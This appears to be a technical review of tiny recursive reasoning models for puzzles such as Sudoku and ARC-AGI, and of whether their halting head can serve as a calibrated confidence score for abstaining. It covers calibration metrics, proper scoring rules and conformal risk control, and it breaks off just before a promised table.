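# Whether small reasoning models can learn to express uncertainty

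## How small recursive models reach one answer, and what measuring confidence would mean

Recursive reasoning models are small neural networks that solve puzzles by applying the same few layers to their own hidden state many times before they output an answer. Two models started this line of research. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network with 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned to solve hard Sudokus, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark from about a thousand examples per task. Four months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler network with 5 to 7 million parameters that scored higher on all of those benchmarks. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. DeepSeek R1, which *Less is More* includes as a comparison,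 has 671 billion.

Both models output only a completed grid, with no estimate of how likely it is to be right. On Sudoku-Extreme, the hardest of the standard Sudoku collections, the Tiny Recursive Model solves 87.4% of about 423,000 test puzzles. Its roughly 53,000 wrong grids have the same form as the right ones. This is tolerable for Sudoku, because each puzzle has one solution and a few lines of ordinary code can check a grid against the rules. ARC-AGI puzzles have no such check, because the task is to find the rule, so a user can only learn which answers to distrust from the model's output.

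### From the puzzle to the grid

When the input is a Sudoku, an embedding layer turns the content of each of the 81 cells (a digit or a blank) into a list of 512 numbers. Together, these lists form the array x, which is the question as the network receives it. *Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) adds that the released code places sixteen extra positions, which belong to no cell, in front of the grid, a detail that matters for confidence. Two other arrays, the answer state y and the reasoning state z, have the same shape as x. Both start from fixed random vectors that are the same for every puzzle.

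The network f has only two layers. One round of recursion consists of two kinds of update:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{(once)}$$

The same weights perform both updates, which differ only in whether the sum includes x. The second update omits x, so the puzzle affects the answer state y only through z. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares z to a language model's written reasoning. Decoding y partway through gives a readable candidate grid, whereas z decodes to nothing that resembles a solution.

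Three such rounds make up one supervision step, and a standard pass has 16 supervision steps. The model therefore applies its network 21 times per step and 336 times in all, updating the answer state 48 times. Each application uses two layers, so the puzzle passes through the equivalent of 672 layers, although the model stores the weights of only two.

Finally, a linear layer called the output head converts each cell's part of the answer state into a score for every possible symbol, and the model fills the cell with the highest-scoring one. The model discards the other scores, but even if it kept them, they would only describe single cells, and the user's question is about the whole grid.

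Nothing in this procedure is random. A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same request, and the spread among them is some indication of how confident the model is. The Tiny Recursive Model gives the same grid every time for the same input, right or wrong, so running it again gives no information about its confidence.

### How training produces a model of this kind

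During training, the code compares the current grid with the correct one after every supervision step, not only after the sixteenth, then computes an error and adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the current y and z, but the code prevents later errors from propagating back into earlier steps. Wang and colleagues call this deep supervision. Through it, the network learns to improve whatever unfinished state it is given. Within a step, the first two of the three rounds only bring the state closer to a solution, and only the last contributes to the weight adjustment.

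Most of this loop comes from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in which Wang and colleagues used two four-layer networks, a low-level one that updates often and a high-level one that updates rarely. They justified this arrangement by analogy with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the analogy. She interpreted the high-level state as the current answer and the low-level state as working memory, and used a single two-layer network to update both. She then reversed her changes one at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. Using two separate networks lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Using four layers instead of two lowered it to 79.5%, apparently because a larger network memorises a thousand training puzzles too easily. Evaluating the raw weights instead of averaging them over the course of training lowered it to 79.9%.

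The largest effect by far came from changing how the error is backpropagated. Wang and colleagues had backpropagated it through only the last update of each network, a shortcut that is mathematically justified if the hidden states have stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that their model applies the shortcut after only four updates, when the states are still changing. She backpropagated the error through the whole final round instead. Going back to the shortcut lowered the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy to 56.5%, close to its predecessor's 55.0%.

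The split into two states has less support from later work. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a single state gave 71.9% and seven states 77.6%, and concluded that two was the natural number. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, later got 92.1% from a single state. In their model, some channels of the state change quickly and others average over many updates. The output comes only from the slow channels, which recreates much of the division between z and y inside one array. The model keeps deep supervision and the halting head, which is the only component of these models that already estimates whether an answer is correct.

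### The halting head

Sixteen steps on every training puzzle would waste most of the effort on puzzles that the model has already solved. Both models therefore have a small additional output that determines when training moves on to a fresh puzzle. This is the halting head (some papers call it the Q head). In the Tiny Recursive Model it is a linear layer that reads the first of the sixteen extra positions in the answer state and returns one number, the halting logit $\hat q$. The logistic function turns that number into a value between 0 and 1:

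$$\sigma(\hat q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\hat q}}$$

A logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88, and a logit of −2 to about 0.12. Let c be 1 if the current grid matches the correct one in every cell, and 0 otherwise. At every supervision step the training code adds this term to the error:

$$L_{\text{halt}} = -\,c \log \sigma(\hat q) \;-\; (1 - c)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(\hat q)\bigr)$$

The loss term is small when the head gives a high value to a correct grid or a low value to a wrong one. Training on a puzzle ends once the head's logit rises above zero, meaning "more likely right than wrong". The head's output therefore has the form of a probability that the answer is right, and the loss in principle favours true probabilities.

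The target is all or nothing, so a Sudoku grid with one wrong cell out of 81 counts the same as a grid with fifty. It also measures agreement with a stored answer. In Sudoku this is the same as being correct, but a maze may have several shortest paths, and a valid path that differs from the stored one counts as wrong. Glass and colleagues found that the stored paths in the released maze data follow the tie-breaking rule of the search program that generated them, and that rotating or mirroring a maze for extra training data breaks this rule. A Tiny Recursive Model that they trained on the transformed paths scored 11.7% on the test mazes, against 84.6% without the extra data. A halting head trained on such labels would learn to predict whether a path matches a tie-breaking convention, rather than whether it is correct.

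In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the head has two outputs, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is whether the current answer is exactly right. The target for continuing is the larger of the head's two outputs one step later. The loop ends when the halting value exceeds the continuing value, so a halting value of 0.3 can end the loop if the continuing value is lower. Computing the continuing target takes another full run of the network at every training step. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed this target, which halved the number of runs and barely changed accuracy (86.1% with it, 87.4% without).

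Early halting also affects what the head learns from. Jolicoeur-Martineau, citing figures from Wang and colleagues, reports that training spends fewer than two of the sixteen steps on each Sudoku on average. Training therefore reaches the late steps mainly on puzzles that the head has not yet passed. At test time every puzzle goes through all sixteen steps, so the head may be read at step sixteen on a puzzle that the model solved at step three, which it was not designed for.

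*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) states that standard inference leaves the head unused and runs every step to get as many answers right as possible. The standard ARC-AGI evaluation also discards a second possible signal, how often a model gives each answer. Both models solve about a thousand rotated, mirrored or recoloured versions of each puzzle, undo the changes, and submit the most frequent answers. A grid that wins with 900 votes looks the same in the results as one that wins with 40. Jolicoeur-Martineau listed as a limitation that the models "can only provide a single deterministic answer", but she was concerned with questions that have several good answers and did not mention confidence.

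### What these models can and cannot do

Researchers train a separate recursive reasoning model from scratch for each benchmark, and each model can do only the task it was trained on. The architecture also depends on the puzzle. The Sudoku version of the Tiny Recursive Model replaces self-attention, the usual mechanism by which positions in a network exchange information, with a fixed pattern of connections between cells. This change raises Sudoku accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the same design scores 0.0% on the mazes.

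Sudoku-Extreme, which Wang and colleagues compiled, gives the models 1,000 training puzzles, and shuffling turns each into a thousand equivalent ones. A good solver program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on the average puzzle. Published accuracies range from 55% to nearly 100%, but they come from different procedures. The 87.4% and 92.1% figures are for one standard pass. Glass and colleagues measured 88.3% for their own training of the Tiny Recursive Model, using the best checkpoint from each run. The weights at the end of training averaged only 77.3%. Two runs that differed only in random seed finished at 70.0% and 84.6%, so a difference of a few points between two papers means little.

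Higher scores come from more computation per puzzle. Glass and colleagues reach 96.7% by running 64 steps instead of the 16 used in training. Sghaier and colleagues reach 98.75% by adding random noise, running each puzzle many times and picking one result. Illouz reaches 99.4% by retrying only the puzzles that the halting head rejects. The highest score that Glass and colleagues list is 99.90%, for a model that Drozdova and colleagues trained with a denoising method.

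The smallest of the strong models has 16,000 parameters. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% accuracy on Sudoku for it, after about ten minutes of training on one graphics processor. The model can be this small in part because much of its knowledge of Sudoku is built in, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model has to learn it from examples. Its cells exchange messages along connections that follow the rows, columns and blocks of the grid, so the network does not have to learn which cells constrain one another. It also uses a search procedure, which strikes out unlikely digits after each supervision step and, if the board is still unsolved, commits one undecided cell at random. If some cell has no digit left, the search starts again. The search can fail by running out of time as well as by producing a wrong grid, and this bears on confidence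 because a time-out is in effect a refusal to answer.

Small recursive models do less well on ARC-AGI. Each task shows two or three pairs of grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 44.6% on the first edition and 7.8% on the harder second edition, ARC-AGI-2. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.5% and 11.7% for a model with an improved training recipe. CHARM, a recurrent model with a large memory for individual tasks, scored much higher, with 84% and 46.7% according to *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026). Much of its gain on the second edition comes from a large set of synthetic puzzles that imitate the rules of the official training tasks.

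| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one pass on Sudoku | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| Tiny Recursive Model, one pass on Sudoku | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| Single-state variant, one pass on Sudoku | 92.1% | 50.0% | 8.3% | Glass and colleagues |
| Improved training recipe | – | 59.5% | 11.7% | *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* |
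| CHARM, with synthetic data | – | 84% | 46.7% | *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* |
| Tiny Recursive Model, many noisy runs | 98.75% | – | – | Sghaier and colleagues |
| Tiny Recursive Model, retries after rejection | 99.4% | – | – | Illouz |
| Message passing, 16,000 parameters, with search | about 99% | – | – | Salvatori and colleagues |

When the Tiny Recursive Model appeared, it beat most large language models on these puzzles. That comparison is now out of date for ARC-AGI, though people still repeat it. The best language-model system in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tables, a purpose-built system based on Grok 4, scored 79.6% on the first edition and 29.4% on the second. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 97.5% on the first edition for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, as it reported in *Claude Opus 5*. CHARM's 46.7% on the second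 edition beats every language-model system in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tables, but those tables stop at September 2025, so the result shows little about how CHARM compares with newer systems.

The specialist models kept their lead longer on pencil puzzles. Sghaier and colleagues tested 49 puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of Sudoku-like logic puzzles. The plain Tiny Recursive Model solved 62.6% of them, while the best single language model solved 34.7% when answering directly. However, the small model had trained on these exact puzzle types, and newer language models have since outperformed those in the test.

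The parameter counts flatter the small models as well. For ARC-AGI they store a separate learned vector for every task in every disguise, and *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* puts the resulting tables at about 448 million parameters for the first edition and 610 million for the second, more than 30 times the size of the network proper. Shrinking the tables sharply costs a lot of accuracy. These vectors exist only for tasks that were present in training. (That is legitimate under the rules, since the example pairs of the test tasks are public, but it does mean that the model cannot simply take on a new task.)

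*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested a Tiny Recursive Model on another set of puzzles, 1,600 tasks about simple concepts such as "above and below". Trained on three examples from each task, the model scored 7.43%, and it solved almost nothing on tasks about order. It used default settings and trained for a tenth as many epochs as in the original ARC-AGI runs, so the score may understate what it could do. Still, it does not look like a general reasoner.

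### What it would mean to measure confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. Let $p_i$ be the confidence on puzzle i, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two properties make these probabilities useful, and a model can have either without the other.

Calibration means that the numbers are true as frequencies: of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

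$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{average confidence}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Separation means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Raw halting logits suffice for this measure because only their order matters.

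The Brier score responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence and what actually happened, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

The practical use of measuring confidence is abstention, where the system declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it also raises selective accuracy if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

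An example with ten puzzles shows how the measures differ. Suppose two models solve the same seven puzzles and fail the same three. Model A gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives its seven right answers 0.99 and its three wrong answers 0.6. For comparison, the table also includes answers given without a confidence. The user takes these as certain, so each counts as a confidence of 1.

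| | Bare answer taken as certain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven right answers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.3 | 0 | 0.187 |
| Brier score | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.108 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy at threshold 0.9 | 70% | no answers | 100% |

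Model A is perfectly calibrated because it outputs 0.7 for every answer and seven of its ten answers are right. But its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, since any threshold accepts either all ten answers or none. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, which is the score you get by predicting the overall success rate for every puzzle.

Model B is badly calibrated. Its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187, nearly all of it from the three wrong answers, which have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0. Yet a confidence threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.99 removes every wrong answer and keeps every right one. B also has a better Brier score than A, (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 ≈ 0.108, despite its miscalibration.

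Model B's defect is also easier to fix. Someone with a batch of labelled puzzles can see that the model is wrong whenever it gives a score of 0.6 and remap its scores accordingly, which reduces both the calibration error and the Brier score to zero. Remapping can't help Model A, because it gives every puzzle the same score.

Calibration still matters to a user who has no labelled puzzles. That user has to treat the scores as probabilities, and would naturally accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. With that threshold of 0.5, Model B answers all ten puzzles and gets three wrong, the same result as having no confidence score. A halting logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so if B's scores came from a halting head, the head would accept all three wrong grids despite an AUROC of 1.

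The measures also have weaknesses. Expected calibration error depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten of Model B's answers fall into one bin, the error is 0.173, the difference between its average confidence of 0.873 and its accuracy of 0.7. Separation depends on which answers are compared. A score may rank several attempts at one puzzle well but rank answers to different puzzles poorly, or the reverse. Whether a model can abstain depends on how well the score ranks answers to different puzzles.

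A highly accurate model can score well on calibration error and Brier score even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. A model that solves 99% of its puzzles and assigns 0.99 confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.01, but its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones. Test sets of 1,000 puzzles are common in this work (Illouz used that many for Sudoku, and so did Salvatori and colleagues). A model with 99% accuracy makes only ten errors on such a set, so any estimate of how well its confidence identifies wrong answers depends on those ten.

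## What theory says about learning confidence and when to abstain

The usual benchmark score is the share of puzzles solved. Under that score a wrong grid costs no more than a blank one, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. Confidence becomes valuable once wrong answers have a price. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns 0. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

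$$p - c\,(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If one mistake cancels four right answers, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. If it cancels only one, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy doesn't penalize mistakes (c = 0), so the best policy is to always answer.

### What separation and calibration each contribute

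The two imaginary models from earlier solve the same seven of ten puzzles. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, while Model B gives its right answers 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.6. With c = 4, answering all ten puzzles scores 7 − 3 × 4 = −5. Model A's confidence is always below the 0.8 threshold, so it abstains on every puzzle and scores 0. Model B answers only the seven puzzles it solved and scores 7.

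Calibration helps Model A, because 0.7 is the correct probability and abstaining is better than losing five points. But no threshold can raise its score above zero, and the seven points come entirely from separation.

Model B's poor calibration starts to lower its score when the penalty is smaller. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so Model B answers every question and scores 4, although it would still have scored 7 with a threshold of 0.8. A threshold computed from the penalty alone is reliable only if the model's confidences are calibrated.

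Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule with every payoff divided by 1 + c. A right answer then earns 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, where τ is the threshold itself. In these units the average score per question is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{selective accuracy} - \tau)$$

A system therefore gains from answering only if its answers are right more often than τ. Answering too few questions can also lower the score. At τ = 0.8, answering half the questions with 90% accuracy scores 0.05 per question, while answering a fifth of them with 99% accuracy scores only 0.038.

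Terven and colleagues credit Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections, and Geifman and El-Yaniv with studying coverage and selective risk (the error rate among released answers) in deep classifiers. A single threshold is enough because, for any fixed number of answers, releasing those with the highest p minimises expected errors. Varying the threshold therefore produces every sensible compromise between errors and refusals, and c determines which one to use.

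### Why the halting loss favours true probabilities

The rule needs p, and the halting head might be able to supply it. Consider a group of puzzles that look identical to the head, of which a share p are solved. If the head outputs the value s for all of them, its average loss is

$$\ell(s) = -p \log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$$

The derivative is

$$\ell'(s) = \frac{s-p}{s(1-s)}$$

The slope of the average loss is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so the average loss has a single minimum, at s = p. A loss with this property is a proper scoring rule. If p is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for an output of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5, and 1.39 for 0.99. Some plausible losses lack this property, such as the absolute difference between s and the outcome. For the same p, its average is 0.7 − 0.4s, so the best output would be 1.

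A flexible enough head with enough training data should therefore learn the true chance of an exact match on its training distribution. The model is deterministic and each grid is either right or wrong, so a chance of 0.7 means that 70% of the puzzles the head cannot tell apart have right answers. The loss encourages calibration, but how well the head separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the information it receives. Model A's constant 0.7 is the optimal output for a head that receives no useful information.

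Under these ideal conditions, the system should release a grid when the halting logit exceeds ln c, because the logistic function turns ln c into c/(1+c), the abstention rule's probability threshold. For c = 4, the logit threshold is about 1.39. The zero threshold for ending training on a puzzle corresponds to c = 1.

In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the derivation covers only the halting output. The continuing output learns from the head's own later values rather than from observed outcomes, so only the halting output could be read as a probability of being right. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) tried two stopping rules at test time, one using the halting output alone and the other using the difference between the two outputs. Neither rule did better than running every step, but they were testing when to stop, not when to abstain.

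Another approach is to put the penalty c into training and let the model learn directly when to abstain. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) explains why this can backfire in reinforcement learning, where a language model makes several attempts at a problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a problem where fewer than c/(1+c) of the submitted answers are right, abstaining scores above average, so training reinforces it. In the paper's simplified mathematical model with c = 1, a solver that starts with a 20% success rate and attempts a quarter of its problems eventually stops attempting any, and its success rate stalls near 31%. If it starts by attempting half of them, it recovers. The Tiny Recursive Model avoids this problem because its grid and its halting value have separate loss terms, and a low halting value does not reduce the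 loss on a wrong grid. Learning a probability also lets the user change c later without retraining.

### Where the argument can fail

The derivation assumes a flexible head, plenty of mistakes to learn from, the same mix of states in training and in use, a label that matches what the user wants, and familiar puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model violates all five assumptions, to different degrees.

The head computes a weighted sum of 512 numbers from a single position of the answer state and adds a constant. It can't check whether a row contains two sevens, so the network has to do that and write the result into that position in a form that a weighted sum can use. The network can learn to do this because, in Jolicoeur-Martineau's code, the halting error propagates back through the last round of recursion and trains the network as well as the head. However, the same two layers also have to solve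 the puzzle, and Glass and colleagues give the halting term only half weight in the total loss. In their single-state model, the head also reads only the slow channels, so evidence of a conflict reaches it with a delay.

A shortage of mistakes to learn from looks more serious. There are only about 1,000 base puzzles, and shuffled copies add no evidence about which kinds of puzzle the model gets wrong. Glass and colleagues found that late in training, the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy keeps rising on training puzzles but falls on held-out ones. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a related model trained on 1,000 base puzzles fell from 87.0% accuracy at its best checkpoint to 12.2% at the end of training. With 5,000 base puzzles and fewer copies of each, it reached 92.8%. When Glass and colleagues trained that model on the 1,000 base puzzles, it solved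 every training puzzle. A halting head trained alongside it would get unfinished grids from the early steps but almost no finished wrong ones, so it might learn to recognise completion instead of correctness.

We can estimate how large the resulting error could be from one of Glass and colleagues' ablations, a single-state model without averaging, which overfits much more than the standard model. It got 99.3% of training answers right but only 55.0% of test answers. Suppose that right grids give a halting head the same kind of input in both sets, that wrong grids do too, and that only the proportions of right and wrong grids differ. The odds learned in training are then too high by a factor of about 116, so a test answer with an even chance of being right gets a confidence of 0.99. The ranking of answers would stay the same, but a threshold computed from the relative harm of wrong answers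 and abstentions would be useless.

Early halting also changes the mix of states, because solved puzzles mostly drop out before the late steps in training but not at test time. It makes the corrections uneven as well, since a wrong grid that the head accepts produces one correction before the puzzle leaves, while a right grid that it rejects stays and produces more. Neither effect does much harm if a solved state looks much the same at step 16 as at step 3. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think it does, because 859 of the 875 puzzles that its attention-based model solved within 512 steps stayed solved.

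A head's output is the probability of meeting the criterion used to label its training data, which can also differ from what the user cares about. Suppose a maze has two shortest paths and the stored answer is equally likely to be either. An ideal head would give a valid path a confidence of 0.5, and with c = 4 the system would withhold it. Krishna and colleagues found valid predictions that differed from the stored path. The designer can choose another criterion, and *Look, Reason, Draw a Region* (2026), which describes a recursive model that predicts a region instead of a grid, tried several. Requiring the predicted region's centre to fall inside the true region was too lenient, while requiring the overlap to exceed half of the two regions' combined area was so strict that the model used nearly its whole recursion budget.

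The target also concerns only the current grid. Krishna and colleagues' attention-based model had not solved 408 puzzles by step sixteen, but it solved 283 of them when run for longer. A low halting value at step sixteen may therefore be correct and still be a reason to keep computing instead of abstaining.

The derivation doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, because a proper scoring rule constrains the output only where there is training data, and nothing in the architecture constrains it elsewhere. As Illouz notes, the released code rescales the vector at every position to the same length, so a strange input can't show up as an unusually long or short vector. The logit depends only on the vector's direction, so an unfamiliar puzzle gets high confidence if its vector happens to point in a direction that gives a high logit.

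Terven and colleagues' results with a much larger language model, Qwen3-14B, suggest that this gap matters in practice. They trained a separate scorer with the same kind of loss to predict whether an answer was right, using questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, using the scorer instead of the original model's calibrated confidence raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second collection, NQ-Open, the scorer still did better than the calibrated confidence but scored worse than never answering.

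Only experiments can show how much these problems hurt the halting head on familiar puzzles, and the first results are good. In Illouz's tests, a threshold of zero rejected 140 of 141 wrong Sudoku grids and 84 of 96 wrong grids on Pencil Puzzle Bench, and no correct ones. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, abstaining on the rejected puzzles would raise the Sudoku score from 295 to 855 out of a possible 859, and the pencil-puzzle score from −172 to 164 out of a possible 212.

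### Why probabilities for single cells are no substitute

One could also estimate confidence without the halting head, from the output head's scores for the symbols in each cell. The function used in training (a variant of softmax) converts these scores into probabilities, and the training loss favours true probabilities here as well. But these probabilities are for individual cells, and they are difficult to combine into one for the whole grid.

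Take a Sudoku with 64 blank cells, each filled with a confidence of 0.99. If the errors were independent, the whole grid would be right with probability

$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

Cell errors are not independent, because each digit constrains the others and a wrong one tends to force wrong digits elsewhere. If each of 64 cells is right with probability 0.99, the whole grid is right with probability 0.99 when errors always occur together, and 1 − 64 × 0.01 = 0.36 when no two ever occur in the same grid. Perfectly calibrated cell probabilities are compatible with anything in between, so they can't determine whether this grid clears a threshold of 0.8. Small errors in the cell probabilities also matter. If cells were independent, a grid probability of 0.8 would require about 0.9965 per cell, which is hard to distinguish from 0.99 by looking at single cells.

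Multiplying cell probabilities also favours puzzles with fewer blanks. At 0.99 per cell, 50 blanks give 0.61 instead of 0.53, even if the model is equally reliable on both puzzles. Chen and Li analyse the same distortion in language models, where adding up the uncertainty of every token can rank a long correct derivation below a short wrong answer. They average only the most uncertain tenth of the tokens. This did better than a plain average in 18 of 36 comparisons and worse in the other 18, so removing the effect of length probably matters more than focusing on the most uncertain tokens. Averaging over a grid's least certain cells might rank grids well, but the result would not be a probability that the grid is right.

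### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a score cutoff that limits errors. The score can be on any numerical scale, so it doesn't have to be a probability. Chen and Li use a version called conformal risk control, which would also work with halting logits.

One freezes the model, runs it on n labelled puzzles that played no part in training, and ranks the wrong answers from most to least confident. Let α be the tolerated share of questions on which the system releases a wrong answer, and let

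$$j = \lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha \rfloor$$

The cutoff is the confidence of the j-th wrong answer in the ranking, and the system releases only answers with strictly higher confidence. With 1,000 puzzles and α = 0.01, j is 10, so the system releases at most nine of the wrong calibration answers. If there are fewer than j wrong answers, it releases every answer, and if j is 0, it releases none.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If one new puzzle from the same source is added to the 1,000, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. A wrong answer to the new puzzle can be released only if it is among the ten most confident wrong answers in the combined set. The chance of that is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. The bound holds for any model and any score.

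However, the bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers released. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, Chen and Li set the limit at 6.5%, and their system released wrong answers on 5.8% of problems. But it released right answers on only 16.6%, so about a quarter of the answers it released were wrong. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, it would score −6.6 points per 100 problems, which is worse than abstaining on all of them.

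The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, but coverage is then lower. The Tiny Recursive Model gets 12.6% of its Sudokus wrong. To release wrong answers on only 1% of all puzzles, it would have to withhold 11.6% of its answers even with a perfect score, and about 92% with a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *BARS* (2026) cites a general result for conformal risk control: if a model's underlying error rate is too high, any method that assumes nothing about the data must abstain on a fixed share of inputs.

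The counting argument assumes that calibration puzzles and new puzzles are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Shuffled copies of one Sudoku don't count as separate puzzles, so a thousand base puzzles with a thousand copies each still give n = 1,000. Chen and Li likewise use one answer per family of related problems. For a new domain, they recalibrate on a few hundred labelled problems, which is easy for Sudoku but hard for ARC-AGI-2, whose public evaluation set has 120 tasks. Even if it calibrated on all 120, the procedure would release no answers for any α below 1/121, or about 0.8%.

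## Measurements of trained models: whether the halting head knows when an answer is wrong

The simplest test of a halting head is to run a trained model on new puzzles and compare the final halting logit with whether the answer grid is correct. This requires no changes to the model, and reading the logit takes almost no extra computation. Two papers give detailed results for the Tiny Recursive Model, one as averages and the other as counts.

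### Average logits on right and wrong answers

Sghaier and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of logic puzzle from Pencil Puzzle Bench and recorded its halting logit after every supervision step on 100 validation puzzles. By the end of the pass, the logit averaged near +6 on puzzles the model ended up solving and near −6 on those it got wrong. The logistic function converts these logits to probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.0025. Taken literally, this means an answer with a logit of +6 has about one chance in 400 of being wrong, the same as the chance that an answer with a logit of −6 is right.

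Sghaier and colleagues conclude that the head reliably indicates success. The gap between the averages is large, but a minority of wrong answers could still have high logits. For example, the wrong answers would still average −6 if one in eight had a logit of +6 and the rest had −7.7.

A hundred puzzles are also too few to check a probability as extreme as 0.9975. The model solves 81.2% of the validation puzzles, so the sample probably contained about 80 right answers. If the true error rate at a logit of +6 were one in 400, 80 answers would contain 0.2 errors on average, and even at one in 100 they would average less than one. You would need about 1,200 answers in a row without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than the logit implies.

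### Accept-or-reject counts

Illouz counted individual answers instead. The study used one model trained on Sudoku-Extreme and another trained on Pencil Puzzle Bench, and accepted a grid if its halting logit was at least zero at the end of the standard pass. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Illouz's counts and show the results of withholding the rejected answers.

| Test set | Accuracy when answering everything | Wrong grids rejected | Right grids rejected | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
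|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, 1,000 puzzles | 85.9% | 140 of 141 | 0 of 859 | 86.0% | 99.9% |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, validation, 308 puzzles | 68.8% | 84 of 96 | 0 of 212 | 72.7% | 94.6% |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench, golden set, 49 puzzles | 67.3% | 15 of 16 | 1 of 33 | 67.3% | 97.0% |

On Sudoku-Extreme, the head accepts all 859 correct grids and one wrong one, so the system answers 860 of 1,000 puzzles. On the validation puzzles, it accepts 212 correct grids and 12 wrong ones. On the golden set, a small collection that the benchmark's creator held out for comparing systems, it rejects 93.8% of the failures and 3.0% of the successes, but these percentages reflect only one accepted failure and one rejected success.

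Illouz does not report an AUROC, the measure of separation, but the counts give a lower bound. Every wrong grid with a negative logit ranks below every right grid with a positive one. On Sudoku-Extreme, this ranks 140 out of every 141 pairs of wrong and right grids correctly, so the AUROC is at least 0.993. On the validation puzzles it is at least 0.875. It could be as high as 1, because the 12 accepted mistakes might all have lower logits than the right answers. A higher threshold would then remove them without rejecting any right answers, but the mistakes might equally have the highest logits.

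As a group, the accepted validation answers (212 right, 12 wrong) score better than abstaining as long as one mistake cancels fewer than about 17.7 right answers. On Sudoku-Extreme the limit is 859, but that figure is based on only one error in 860 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate there runs from almost zero to about 0.65%, so the real limit could be nearer 150. For the validation answers, the interval runs from about 3% to 9%.

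### Which mistakes get through

The 12 accepted mistakes on Pencil Puzzle Bench are spread unevenly across the puzzle types. The following table shows the share of wrong grids rejected for each type, as reported by Illouz, converted back into counts.

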